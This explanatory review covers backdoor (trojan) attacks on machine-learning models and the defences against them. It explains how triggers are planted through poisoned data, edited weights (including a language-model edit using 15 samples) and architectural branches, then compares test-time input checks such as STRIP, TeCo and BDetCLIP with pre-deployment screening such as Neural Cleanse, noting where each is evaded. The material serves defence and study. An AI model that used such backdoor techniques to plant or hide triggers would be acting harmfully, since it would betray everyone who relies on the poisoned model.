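# Test-time defences against poisoned machine-learning models, and why defenders often screen models before deployment

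## Poisoned models and the points at which a defence can act

A poisoned model is a machine-learning model that an attacker has altered so that it gives an output the attacker chose in advance whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor or a trojan. The threat matters because many organisations download models, buy them or pay someone else to train them, and then have to decide whether to trust them.

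A defender in that position can examine the model before anyone relies on it (pre-deployment screening) and can try to remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights (cleaning). The defender can also leave the model as it is and check each input as it arrives (a test-time defence).

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Most research on backdoors has used classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given an image, a classifier calculates a probability for each class and outputs the most probable class as the label. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels on a large set of examples. The weights can capture any pattern that links the images to the labels, including one that an attacker supplies.

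The standard illustration is a scenario in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) in which a user has an outside firm train a network. The user specifies the network's structure, and the firm returns the weights. Because the user does not fully trust the firm, they withhold some labelled images and accept the model only if its accuracy on those images reaches a target.

The researchers then acted as the dishonest firm. They took a system that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and copied some of its training images. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copied stop sign and changed its label to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

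The resulting model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It also classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, and about 94% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb or a flower. The researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

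The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% in the yellow-square model and to 76.3% in the bomb model. A user who could compare the model with an unpoisoned version might have questioned the drop. But the user has no such version, and weakness on one class of sign looks like an ordinary fault.

### What an accuracy test measures

If an attacker alters *M* of the *N* samples in a training set, the poisoning rate is *M*/*N*. The trigger function φ takes a clean image *x* and a trigger *t* and returns the altered image φ(*x*, *t*). In the stop-sign case, the function pastes a square. It can also blend in a faint second image or warp the picture slightly, and some attacks generate a different trigger for every input. The attacker may change the labels of the altered samples, as Gu and colleagues did, or leave them correct (a "clean-label" attack), which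 makes the tampering harder to notice when a person checks the data.

Two measures describe the finished model:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, and an attacker adds a trigger to 500 of them and relabels them all as one target class. The poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1%. Training produces a model with 94% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. On 10,000 clean test images it gets 9,400 right. If the attacker stamps the trigger on 1,000 images, 990 of them come out as the target class. (A sound model that ignored the trigger would not score zero on this measure. If the 1,000 images included the target class in its usual proportion, about 10% of them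 would belong there anyway.)

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%.

The user in this example sees only the 94%, because clean accuracy is measured on images without the trigger and attack success rate on images with it. A larger clean test set would estimate the 94% more precisely but still leave the 99% unmeasured. Even if ten of the 10,000 test images happened to carry the trigger, the model would get nearly all ten wrong, and measured accuracy would fall only from 94% to about 93.9%. To measure the attack success rate directly, the user would need the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret and which can be almost anything.

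*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that cruder poisoning, meant only to ruin a model, lowers its general accuracy, and an ordinary test detects the drop.

### Data, weights and architecture

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's training data, its weights or its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections).

An attacker can poison the data without access to the model, and the developer who trains it may be honest. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes one method that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Large datasets are often spread across many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve altered files to everyone who still downloads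 from it.

Someone who has the model file can change the weights without tampering with the original training data, either by training the model further on poisoned examples or by editing the weights directly. Reese and colleagues cite a method that edits a language model using 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches an attack success rate near 100%. Weights can also be changed after deployment by a "rowhammer" attack, in which a hostile program on the same machine flips bits in the memory that holds them. Gao and colleagues point out that offline inspection cannot prevent this, because the model was sound when the defender inspected it.

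An architectural backdoor is built into a network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a typical design, in which a side branch outputs zero on ordinary inputs and overrides the main calculation when the trigger appears. The branch does not depend on learned weights, so replacing every weight leaves it in place. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), such backdoors survived retraining from scratch on a new dataset. Childress and colleagues also report an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who wiped all the weights of two poisoned models and retrained both on clean data. The architectural backdoor still had a 96.2% attack success rate, while the rate for a BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2%.

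Researchers disagree about how easily a buyer would notice such a branch. Reese and colleagues think it would be fairly easy, because most models follow well-known published designs and any departure needs explaining. Partly for this reason, TrojAI concentrated on backdoors in the weights, so its results have little relevance to architectural ones. But in a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers spotted the added part. Both views can be right if the buyer uses a program to compare the model with a reference design, rather than relying on a person to read through it. Even then, the comparison has to cover the file that will run, because a tampered compiler or export tool can insert a branch after the source code has passed review, as Childress and colleagues warn.

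### Triggered inputs and adversarial inputs

A triggered input is easy to confuse with an adversarial input because both arrive while the model is in use and both produce a wrong answer. An adversarial input, however, is altered to cause an error in a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as exploiting bugs in non-malicious models.

Adversarial inputs and backdoors differ in what the attacker controls and when. To make an adversarial input, the attacker starts with a finished model and searches for a change to the input that fools it, usually a new change for each input. To use a backdoor, the attacker first chooses a pattern and makes the model respond to it, and can then add the same pattern to any input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,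 therefore notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time.

A backdoor leaves traces in the model before the first triggered input arrives, so a defender can look for them in advance. In the stop-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. But sound models have weak spots too, and a defender searching for backdoors can mistake these for one. Reese and colleagues report that such false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI.

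### Where a defence can act

A defence can act at four stages, and each one demands something different of the defender.

| Stage | What the defender works on | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | Access to the data and a say in what goes into training |
| During training | The training procedure | The data, the procedure and the computing power to run it |
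| On the finished model | The weights and architecture | The model file and, for many methods, some clean inputs |
| On each input in use | The input and the model's response to it | A place in the running system between the user and the model |

Authors divide these stages differently. Abad and colleagues use "post-training" for both of the last two rows. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) sorts defences by whether they act before or after deployment.

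Defences can also be divided into offline and online. An offline defence runs apart from the model's normal work and has no deadline, so it can spend hours on a dataset or a set of weights. An online defence runs while the model is answering, so every user waits for it. This division only partly matches the stages at which defences act, since Abad and colleagues class several methods that alter training as online. It is simpler for a defender who starts with a finished model. Inspecting the model is usually offline work and, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), needs to be done only once. Checking inputs is online work that continues for as long as the model is in use.

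People who download or buy a model can usually defend against poisoning only at the last two stages. Training is over by the time they get the model, and the supplier may not release the data or may have collected it from the web without keeping a full record. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Buyers could in principle discard the weights and retrain on trusted data, but they acquired a trained model to avoid that expense, and retraining would not remove an architectural backdoor.

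Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed begin after training. They consider this lopsided, since such a defence has to assume that the attack has already succeeded, and they want more work on the earlier stages. That is good advice for people who train models, but it does little for people who download them.

The defender may have little to work with even at the last two stages. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), the defender can see the network's structure and the weights of its last layer, but has no training or test data and no powerful hardware. *When the World Lies* (2026) concerns poisoned world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The defender can repair the downloaded model on clean data or filter suspicious inputs later, but must do either without ever having seen an example of the trigger. Customers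 who can use a closed model only through its owner's online service have even less to work with, because they cannot inspect the weights.

### Scoring a detector

Many defences are detectors, which flag models or inputs that look suspicious. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned models or triggered inputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless models or inputs that it flags.

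Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds, where the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

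Suppose a detector gives two poisoned models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean model, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Despite this fairly high AUC, the defender can catch both poisoned models only by setting the threshold below 0.4, which also flags the clean model at 0.6 and gives a false-positive rate of at least one in three. A threshold high enough to avoid any false alarm would miss the poisoned model at 0.4.

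False-positive rates also mean different things for models and for inputs. A screening tool with a 5% rate wrongly rejects one clean model in twenty, and each rejection is a single event that a person can investigate. An input filter with the same rate wrongly blocks one harmless request in twenty for as long as the model is in use.

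## The case for checking each input while the model is in use

Because a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, an attacker has to send the trigger through the defender's system to exploit a poisoned model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) base their case for test-time defence on this dependency in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. A defender who checks inputs will see the trigger, though unlabelled and among many harmless inputs, whereas one who inspects a finished model has to find a secret pattern without having seen an example of it.

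Judging one input is also a smaller problem than searching for every possible trigger. A trigger can have any shape, colour, size or position, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP*. When checking one image, the defender only has to decide whether it contains a trigger, and can alter the image and watch how the model responds.

Customers of an online service, who cannot inspect the model's weights, can also use some of these checks, because they require only the model's answers. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) compare such a check to a firewall that blocks malicious inputs and helps to trace their source. Liu and colleagues call it the last line of defence for people who have adopted a model they cannot vouch for.

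Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) add in *IBD-PSC* that many people who download models lack the hardware for training. Filtering the training data, changing the training procedure, inspecting the model and repairing it usually all involve some training, while checking an input only means running the model a few more times. But those extra runs recur with every input, so this argument does not show which approach uses less computing power in the long run.

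A check also lets the owner keep using a valuable model that may be poisoned. It doesn't change the weights, so the model stays as accurate as before on ordinary inputs that pass. Because many checks depend only on how the model responds, they could in principle catch a backdoor added after the model was inspected, such as by flipping bits in memory. Most of the experiments below use backdoors planted during training, so they provide little evidence about that advantage.

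Checking each input can still miss triggers, because every check relies on an assumption about how triggered inputs behave, and attackers can choose triggers that break it. The damage from a miss is immediate, since the model acts on an input as soon as it passes the check.

### STRIP, step by step

STRIP was the first test-time detector that needed only the model's outputs, according to Liu and colleagues. It exploits the fact that the same trigger works on almost any input, which makes a backdoor useful to an attacker.

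The researchers demonstrated the idea on handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square on 600 of 50,000 training images, relabelled those images as 7 and trained a model. The model labelled 98.86% of clean digits correctly and classified 99.86% of stamped digits as a 7. They then blended a clean 8 with other digits, one at a time, and the model's answer changed with the digit they added. When they did the same with a stamped 8, the model answered 7 every time.

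For each incoming image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set that the defender holds.
3. Run the *N* blended images through the model and record the probability it assigns to each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction and take the average.
5. Flag the original image if the average falls below a threshold.

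Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of class *i*, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. With four classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2, when all four are equally likely. A prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.85 bits. A prediction with 0.99 on one class and 0.01 on another has an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

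Suppose *N* is 4. A clean image might give entropies of 1.85, 1.60, 1.20 and 0.95 bits, which average 1.40. A triggered image might give about 0.08 bits each time. With a threshold of 0.50 bits, the defender would flag the triggered image and pass the clean one.

STRIP's formula measures how uncertain each prediction is, although the idea behind it is to check whether the *N* predictions agree. If a model confidently gave each blended copy a different label, the average entropy would be low and STRIP would flag the image even though the predictions disagreed. The method works to the extent that blending two clean images produces a picture that fits no single class well.

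The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues calculate the entropy of many clean inputs, assume the values are normally distributed and choose the false-positive rate they can accept. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30 in one test. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a 1% false-positive rate gives a threshold of about 0.27, close to the 0.28 the researchers used.

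This approximation fails when the defender wants very few false alarms. On one of the digit models, a false-positive rate of 0.05% gave a threshold below zero. Entropy cannot be negative, so that threshold would never flag any input.

With *N* at 100, the researchers tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. On CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images at false-positive rates of 2%, 1% or 0.5%. It did worse on digits stamped with the small square, missing 1.85% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the overall figure of under 1% in the paper's abstract. To miss fewer than 1% of the stamped digits, the defender had to accept false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

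STRIP also worked against triggers that an inspector might find difficult. It made no errors when the trigger was a cartoon cat blended over the whole picture, or when ten different triggers all led to the same class.

STRIP has more trouble detecting a trigger that works only on some classes. In one experiment, such a trigger made the model classify seven kinds of image, from aeroplanes to frogs, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but rarely affected ships or trucks. Blending in a picture from another class can then disrupt the attack as well as the image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but the researchers concluded that a defender with no triggered samples would probably fail to detect this kind of backdoor. They had excluded it from the attacks that STRIP was meant to stop.

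STRIP failed more generally against newer triggers. When Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.989 against the patch used in BadNets. It fell to 0.475 against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, and to 0.498 against one that generates a different faint pattern for each image. The last two scores are no better than guessing, likely because blending damages a subtle trigger as much as it damages the picture.

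### Consistency under scaling and corruption

Researchers responded by looking for other changes that affect clean and triggered images differently. SCALE-UP brightens the image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping values at the maximum. The score is the fraction of these five copies that get the same label as the original, and the defender flags images whose score exceeds a threshold. This takes five extra queries and needs only the predicted labels, not the probabilities.

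The method is based on how poisoned models responded as Guo and colleagues multiplied the pixel values. The model's average confidence in its original label fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, it fell for both. They also prove a version of this result, but the proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and considers the limit in which poisoned training images are as numerous as clean ones. Attackers typically poison a few per cent of the data, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

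Images from some classes keep their predicted label when brightened, even without a trigger, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP therefore uses a few clean images from each class to adjust the score for what is normal in that class.

Hou and colleagues describe a different problem, caused by the cap on pixel values, which run from 0 to 255 in a standard image. Black pixels stay at 0 and white pixels at 255 whatever the multiplier, so a clean black-and-white image barely changes and looks suspicious. When the trigger is a white square, the area around it may also turn white. The trigger then disappears, the label changes and the poisoned image passes as clean.

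Liu and colleagues tried a wider range of changes. Their method, TeCo, applies 15 common kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the model's label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

With five kinds of corruption, a clean image might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of about 0.5. A triggered image might lose its label at levels 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, a standard deviation of about 2.4. The triggered image's levels vary more because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others leave it intact, while most corruptions degrade an ordinary object at a similar pace. TeCo therefore flags images whose results are uneven, whereas SCALE-UP flags images whose label stays the same.

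TeCo also needs only labels, and it uses no clean images. Liu and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on five datasets and reported an AUC about 10% higher than that of earlier detectors. But its assumption does not hold for every network. In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2023) found that TeCo's AUC dropped to about 0.5 on VGG, a common network design.

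### Changing the model instead of the input

Unlike pixel values, weights have no fixed maximum, so a defender can increase them without reaching a limit. Hou and colleagues used this property in a check called IBD-PSC. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers using two sets of learned numbers. IBD-PSC makes several copies of the model and multiplies these numbers by a factor such as 1.5, starting with the last of these layers and including more of them in each copy. It then runs the incoming image through all the copies and averages their confidence in the original model's label. It treats a high average as a sign that the image contains a trigger.

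In poisoned models, confidence fell for clean images as more layers were amplified, but hardly changed for triggered ones. The researchers explain this with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions about the signals inside the network, strong enough amplification pushes a poisoned model towards the attacker's target class whatever the input is. A clean image then loses its label, while a triggered image keeps the target label it already has. A clean image that belongs to the target class should therefore keep its label too, so false alarms may cluster in that class.

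The researchers tested IBD-PSC against 13 attacks. It needs the model's weights and a small number of clean images, and it works only on networks with batch-normalisation layers.

### Comparing an input with clean ones

The checks described so far look for a particular reaction to a particular change. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general test of whether an input looks like the clean ones, because the defender does not know what triggered inputs look like.

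The method uses the activations near the end of the network, a list of numbers that summarises the input. From a set of clean inputs, 1,000 by default, the defender calculates the average list and how much the numbers vary together. The defender then scores each new input by its distance from that average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs vary little. This score is the Mahalanobis distance, adjusted to keep the calculation stable when the list is long. A high score triggers an alarm.

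This work's distinguishing feature is a guarantee about false alarms. The defender chooses a maximum false-positive rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail. The defender then sets the threshold so that a share 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) of *n* clean reference inputs score below it. The square-root term is a safety margin for the limited sample size.

With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40/2,000), or about 0.043. For a maximum false-positive rate α of 5%, the defender sets the threshold at the 0.95 + 0.043 = 0.993 quantile of the clean scores, so only about seven of the 1,000 clean inputs score above it. This sample is too small for a limit of 1%, because α has to be larger than the margin. That limit would require roughly 18,500 clean inputs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at the highest clean score and the guarantee no longer applies.

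The guarantee also requires future clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the reference set. A traffic camera calibrated in summer may capture different images in winter, and the 5% limit would not cover them. There is no matching guarantee about missed triggers, and Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove one without assuming something about the triggered inputs.

In experiments, false-positive rates agreed with the theoretical limit. Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the new method's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1.0, while STRIP's ranged from 0.39 to 1.0. The new method was less consistent on traffic signs, with an AUC of 0.99 against six attacks but 0.76 and 0.71 against two others.

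One of STRIP's lowest scores, an AUC of 0.39, means that triggered images tended to look *less* suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the detection rule would raise the AUC to 0.61, but a defender who does not know which attack they face cannot know when to reverse it.

The defender's access limits the choice among these checks:

| Check | Access to the model | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | A held-out set |
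| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or a few per class |
| TeCo | Labels | None |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | A few |
| Xian and colleagues | Internal activations | 1,000 by default |

The argument from access fully applies only to checks that work from a model's answers alone. IBD-PSC needs the model's weights, so anyone who can run it could also inspect the model itself. They would need another reason to prefer an input check, either that it needs fewer resources or that it gives better results.

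### Removing the trigger from the input

A defender can also try to disable the trigger without first deciding whether there is one. The simplest way is to blur or otherwise transform every image before the model classifies it. This assumes the trigger is more fragile than the object in the picture, which is only sometimes true. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some transformations weakened a backdoor and others did not. Blurring every image can also reduce accuracy on harmless images.

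Later methods were designed to alter the image less. NEO repaints random areas of the image in its dominant colour, on the assumption that the trigger occupies one small area. Other methods rebuild the image with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct pictures. Guan and colleagues object that this requires a suitable autoencoder and slows every prediction.

A 2026 method called TRIM limits the changes to suspicious regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, describe a procedure that needs only the model's labels and no clean samples:

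1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM sets aside the largest regions, which probably show the main object or the background.
3. It fills in each remaining region, one at a time, with plausible content. Small images get a simple algorithm that spreads neighbouring pixels inwards, and larger ones get an image generator.
4. It sends each altered image to the classifier. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
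5. It goes back to the original image, fills in all the suspicious regions together and asks the classifier for a final label.

TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. When a similar region appears in a later image, TRIM can reuse the earlier result instead of repeating the test.

TRIM's best results across several datasets and attacks were an attack success rate of 1.16% and a clean accuracy of 87.87%, so a defender should not expect to get both at once.

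TRIM can mistake an important part of an image, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, for a trigger, because removing it can also change the label. The size limit in step 2 reduces that risk, but it also lets a trigger escape if it ends up in a large region. TRIM can also miss triggers when an image contains more than one, because it tests regions one at a time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a weak trigger can escape while a stronger one determines the label. Two equally strong triggers for the same class might both escape, since removing either one would leave the other.

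### Using triggered inputs to repair the model

Filtering leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to continue indefinitely. Guan and colleagues instead use the attacker's own inputs to remove the backdoor. Their method, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2024, takes a batch of 100 unlabelled images sent to the model, about ten of which carry the trigger.

The detection stage assumes that a backdoor tends to depend on a few neurons. For each image, the method switches off neurons that the image activates strongly but that contribute little to the model's other work. It then counts how many predictions change across the batch. If the image carries a trigger, switching off these neurons tends to disable the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images change too. The method treats the six images that cause the most changes as suspects.

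The repair stage estimates how much each neuron contributes to the attack and to ordinary accuracy. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. The method removes neurons in many random orders and records how much performance changes with each removal. Then it permanently switches off the neurons that strongly affect the labels of the suspect inputs but have little effect on the labels of the whole batch.

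On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate across seven attacks from 88.18% to 2.32%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. The method also worked on VGG, where the attack success rate was 2.64%. With TeCo as the detector, the rate was 65.59%, so the repair depends heavily on finding the right images.

An attacker can make detection harder by sending triggers rarely. When only 1% of inputs carried a trigger and some batches had none, the researchers pooled 20 batches and combined their detector with TeCo. The average attack success rate still fell to 5.70%, but accuracy on clean inputs dropped to 84.50%.

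This approach closely resembles the cleaning that defenders do before deployment, since it changes the weights and requires access to them, but the defender works from real triggered inputs rather than clean data. The model may already have acted on the first triggered inputs by the time the batch is complete. The method could also harm a sound model, because it always picks six suspects, even from a batch with no triggers in it. When the researchers chose the suspects at random, the repair lowered accuracy by 8.58 percentage points, and a false alarm might do similar damage.

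### Image-text models and object detectors

Up to 2024, most of this work concerned image classifiers. Since then, researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of model, where the older checks often fail. *UFID* (2024), an early extension to image generators, reports an average AUC of nearly 1.0 for models that generate images without a prompt and about 0.9 for those that follow one.

Image-text models have received more attention. The best known is CLIP, which learned from about 400 million images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. To classify an image, it compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match. In a poisoned CLIP, adding the trigger to an image makes its numbers similar to those of the caption for the attacker's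 class.

Niu, He and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *BDetCLIP* that a trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that matches a caption but not what the caption describes. Their check, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, uses a language model to write two kinds of text for every class. One describes the class, such as the shape, colour and behaviour of a goldfish. The other adds an irrelevant sentence to the class name, such as one about sunlight on a busy street. For each class, the check subtracts the image's similarity to the irrelevant text from its similarity to the description, then adds up the differences. Changing the text affects these similarities less for a triggered image than for a clean one, so the check flags images with a low total.

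On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BDetCLIP's average AUC was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the attacker's target class. TeCo scored between 0.881 and 0.945, but did better than BDetCLIP against some attacks that blend a faint trigger into the image. SCALE-UP scored 0.72 to 0.74, and STRIP scored below 0.5. BDetCLIP was also faster than all three, and it needs only the numbers that CLIP produces for images and texts.

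BDetCLIP's results depend on the wording. Its average AUC for one target class dropped from 0.950 to 0.862 when the irrelevant text grew from at most 10 words to at most 30. It did worse against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, scoring 0.694 compared with STRIP's 0.794. After a repair method had fine-tuned the poisoned model, BDetCLIP's score rose to 0.909, even though the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time. A repair that fails on its own may still make triggers easier to detect, though this result covers only one attack and one target class.

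Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, develop the same intuition further. A clean picture of a banana should be close to the caption CLIP chose and to paraphrases of it, whereas a triggered picture is close to the caption but far from its paraphrases. Their method, Subspace Detection, generates paraphrases of the predicted caption and uses them to map the surrounding region of meaning. It then finds the part of that region that best separates clean from triggered images, and flags any image that lies far from that part. The researchers report that it significantly outperforms earlier detectors against leading attacks. BDetCLIP compares an image with texts for every class, while Subspace Detection concentrates on the one caption an attacker would have had to target.

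Object detectors draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each one, so an attacker can do more than cause a wrong label. A trigger can make the detector report a person where there is nobody, or miss a real person. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check called TRACE that treats these two effects separately.

TRACE looks for triggers by faintly blending different backgrounds into the image. Detectors rely partly on context (a car is more plausible on a road than in a volcano), so their confidence in a real object varies with the background, while their confidence in a trigger hardly changes. Confidence is also stable for some real objects, notably stop signs, whose uniform shape and colour make them easy to recognise anywhere. TRACE compares such objects with reference pictures to avoid flagging them.

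When a trigger hides an object, the detector draws no box around it, so TRACE has no confidence score to measure. TRACE instead pastes small copies of the stop sign at many positions in the image. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign wherever it is. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near a trigger that hides objects, but recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger may also make the hidden object reappear.

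Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 poisoned models, covering seven attacks, and report an overall AUC of 0.897. Averages for each combination of detector and dataset ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On the same models, STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and a check based on image frequencies averaged between 0.46 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. TRACE did worst, at 0.75 to 0.85, against an attack whose trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella, so that the image contains no foreign pattern to find.

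These results partly support the case for test-time defence. Researchers have repeatedly found a measurable difference between triggered and clean inputs, even in models where the older checks failed, but they had to find a new difference for each kind of model. Checks for text models have their own problems, discussed later under large language models.

### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse the input, as Niu and colleagues propose for CLIP. This suits a service that can return an error or pass the request to a person, but it works less well for a moving car, which still needs to read the sign. Refusal also only weakens the attack. Someone who sticks a trigger on a stop sign can no longer make the system read it as a speed-limit sign, but may still prevent the system from reading it.

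Purifying a suspicious input, unlike refusing it, still gives the user an answer. TRIM, for example, fills in the suspicious regions before the model gives its final label. False alarms therefore do less harm, because a harmless image that loses one small region will often still get the right label. This lets a defender who purifies inputs use a more sensitive threshold than one who refuses them.

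A defender with access to the weights can also correct the model's answer by repairing the model as Guan and colleagues describe and running the flagged input through the repaired version. The flagged inputs are worth keeping in any case. Liu and colleagues note that they give other defences information about the trigger, which someone inspecting the model beforehand does not have.

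## The case for screening and cleaning a model before it is deployed

A defender who inspects a model before using it has no triggered input to learn from, but does have the whole model and plenty of time. Much of the research on backdoors assumes this position. Guan, Liang and He (2024) write in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* that earlier researchers mainly repaired poisoned models before deployment, using clean data. They had a reason to stress this, since they were proposing to repair models with triggered inputs instead. But the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency, also focused on the period before deployment in its TrojAI programme. IARPA's description of the programme, *TrojAI*, states the goal as software that detects backdoors in finished AI systems before anyone deploys them.

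It is harder to say how common the preference is across the field. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defences begin after training, but this includes test-time checks, so it is an upper limit on the share that are purely post-training methods of screening or cleaning. Another 33% act during training. Of the eight post-training methods the researchers tested themselves, six run offline and two, including SCALE-UP, run online. They picked these eight for variety, recency and working code, so the ratio may not hold for the rest.

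Researchers also pay attention to test-time checks such as STRIP, which is the second most popular baseline in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, just ahead of fine-pruning, a cleaning method. The preference for screening and cleaning before deployment seems stronger among people who repair models than among those who only want to detect an attack.

### Reasons to act before deployment

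The most practical reason to screen a model before deployment is time. Inspection is done offline, so an inspector can let a search run overnight and usually has to do it only once. An owner who later changes the weights, for example by training the model on new data, should inspect it again.

Users also get their answers sooner when the model is cleaned before deployment, because checking each input causes a delay. Guan and colleagues object to this delay, and they consider repairing the model generally more effective because the backdoor is in the model rather than in the input.

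IARPA emphasises the risk of an AI system failing during a critical task. Although IARPA does not put it this way, it follows that screening can find a backdoor before it harms anyone, whereas a test-time check can detect the trigger only during a real attack. But if screening misses the backdoor and the defender has no other protection, every later attack that uses the trigger can succeed.

Inspection also lets a buyer refuse the model. Reese and colleagues describe detection as a way to decide whether to trust a model that someone else built. But they report that discarding a valuable model was often impractical, which is one reason TrojAI moved on to cleaning in its later years.

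IARPA warns that a backdoor may survive when someone adapts a published model to a new task. If so, this is another reason to screen models before deployment, since screening one popular model could protect everyone who builds on it. With test-time defences, each of those people would have to run their own check.

All of these reasons depend on inspectors being able to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The two main methods they try are trigger inversion and weight analysis.

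### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion works backwards from the attacker's goal by searching, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to many different images. A small patch can do this for the attacker's target label in a poisoned classifier, on almost any image, while a sound classifier should require a much larger alteration. If one label needs a suspiciously small patch, the model may be poisoned.

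Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the standard example. It describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern *p* holds the colours of the patch, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the patch replaces the original image. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each label *t*, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

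average of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

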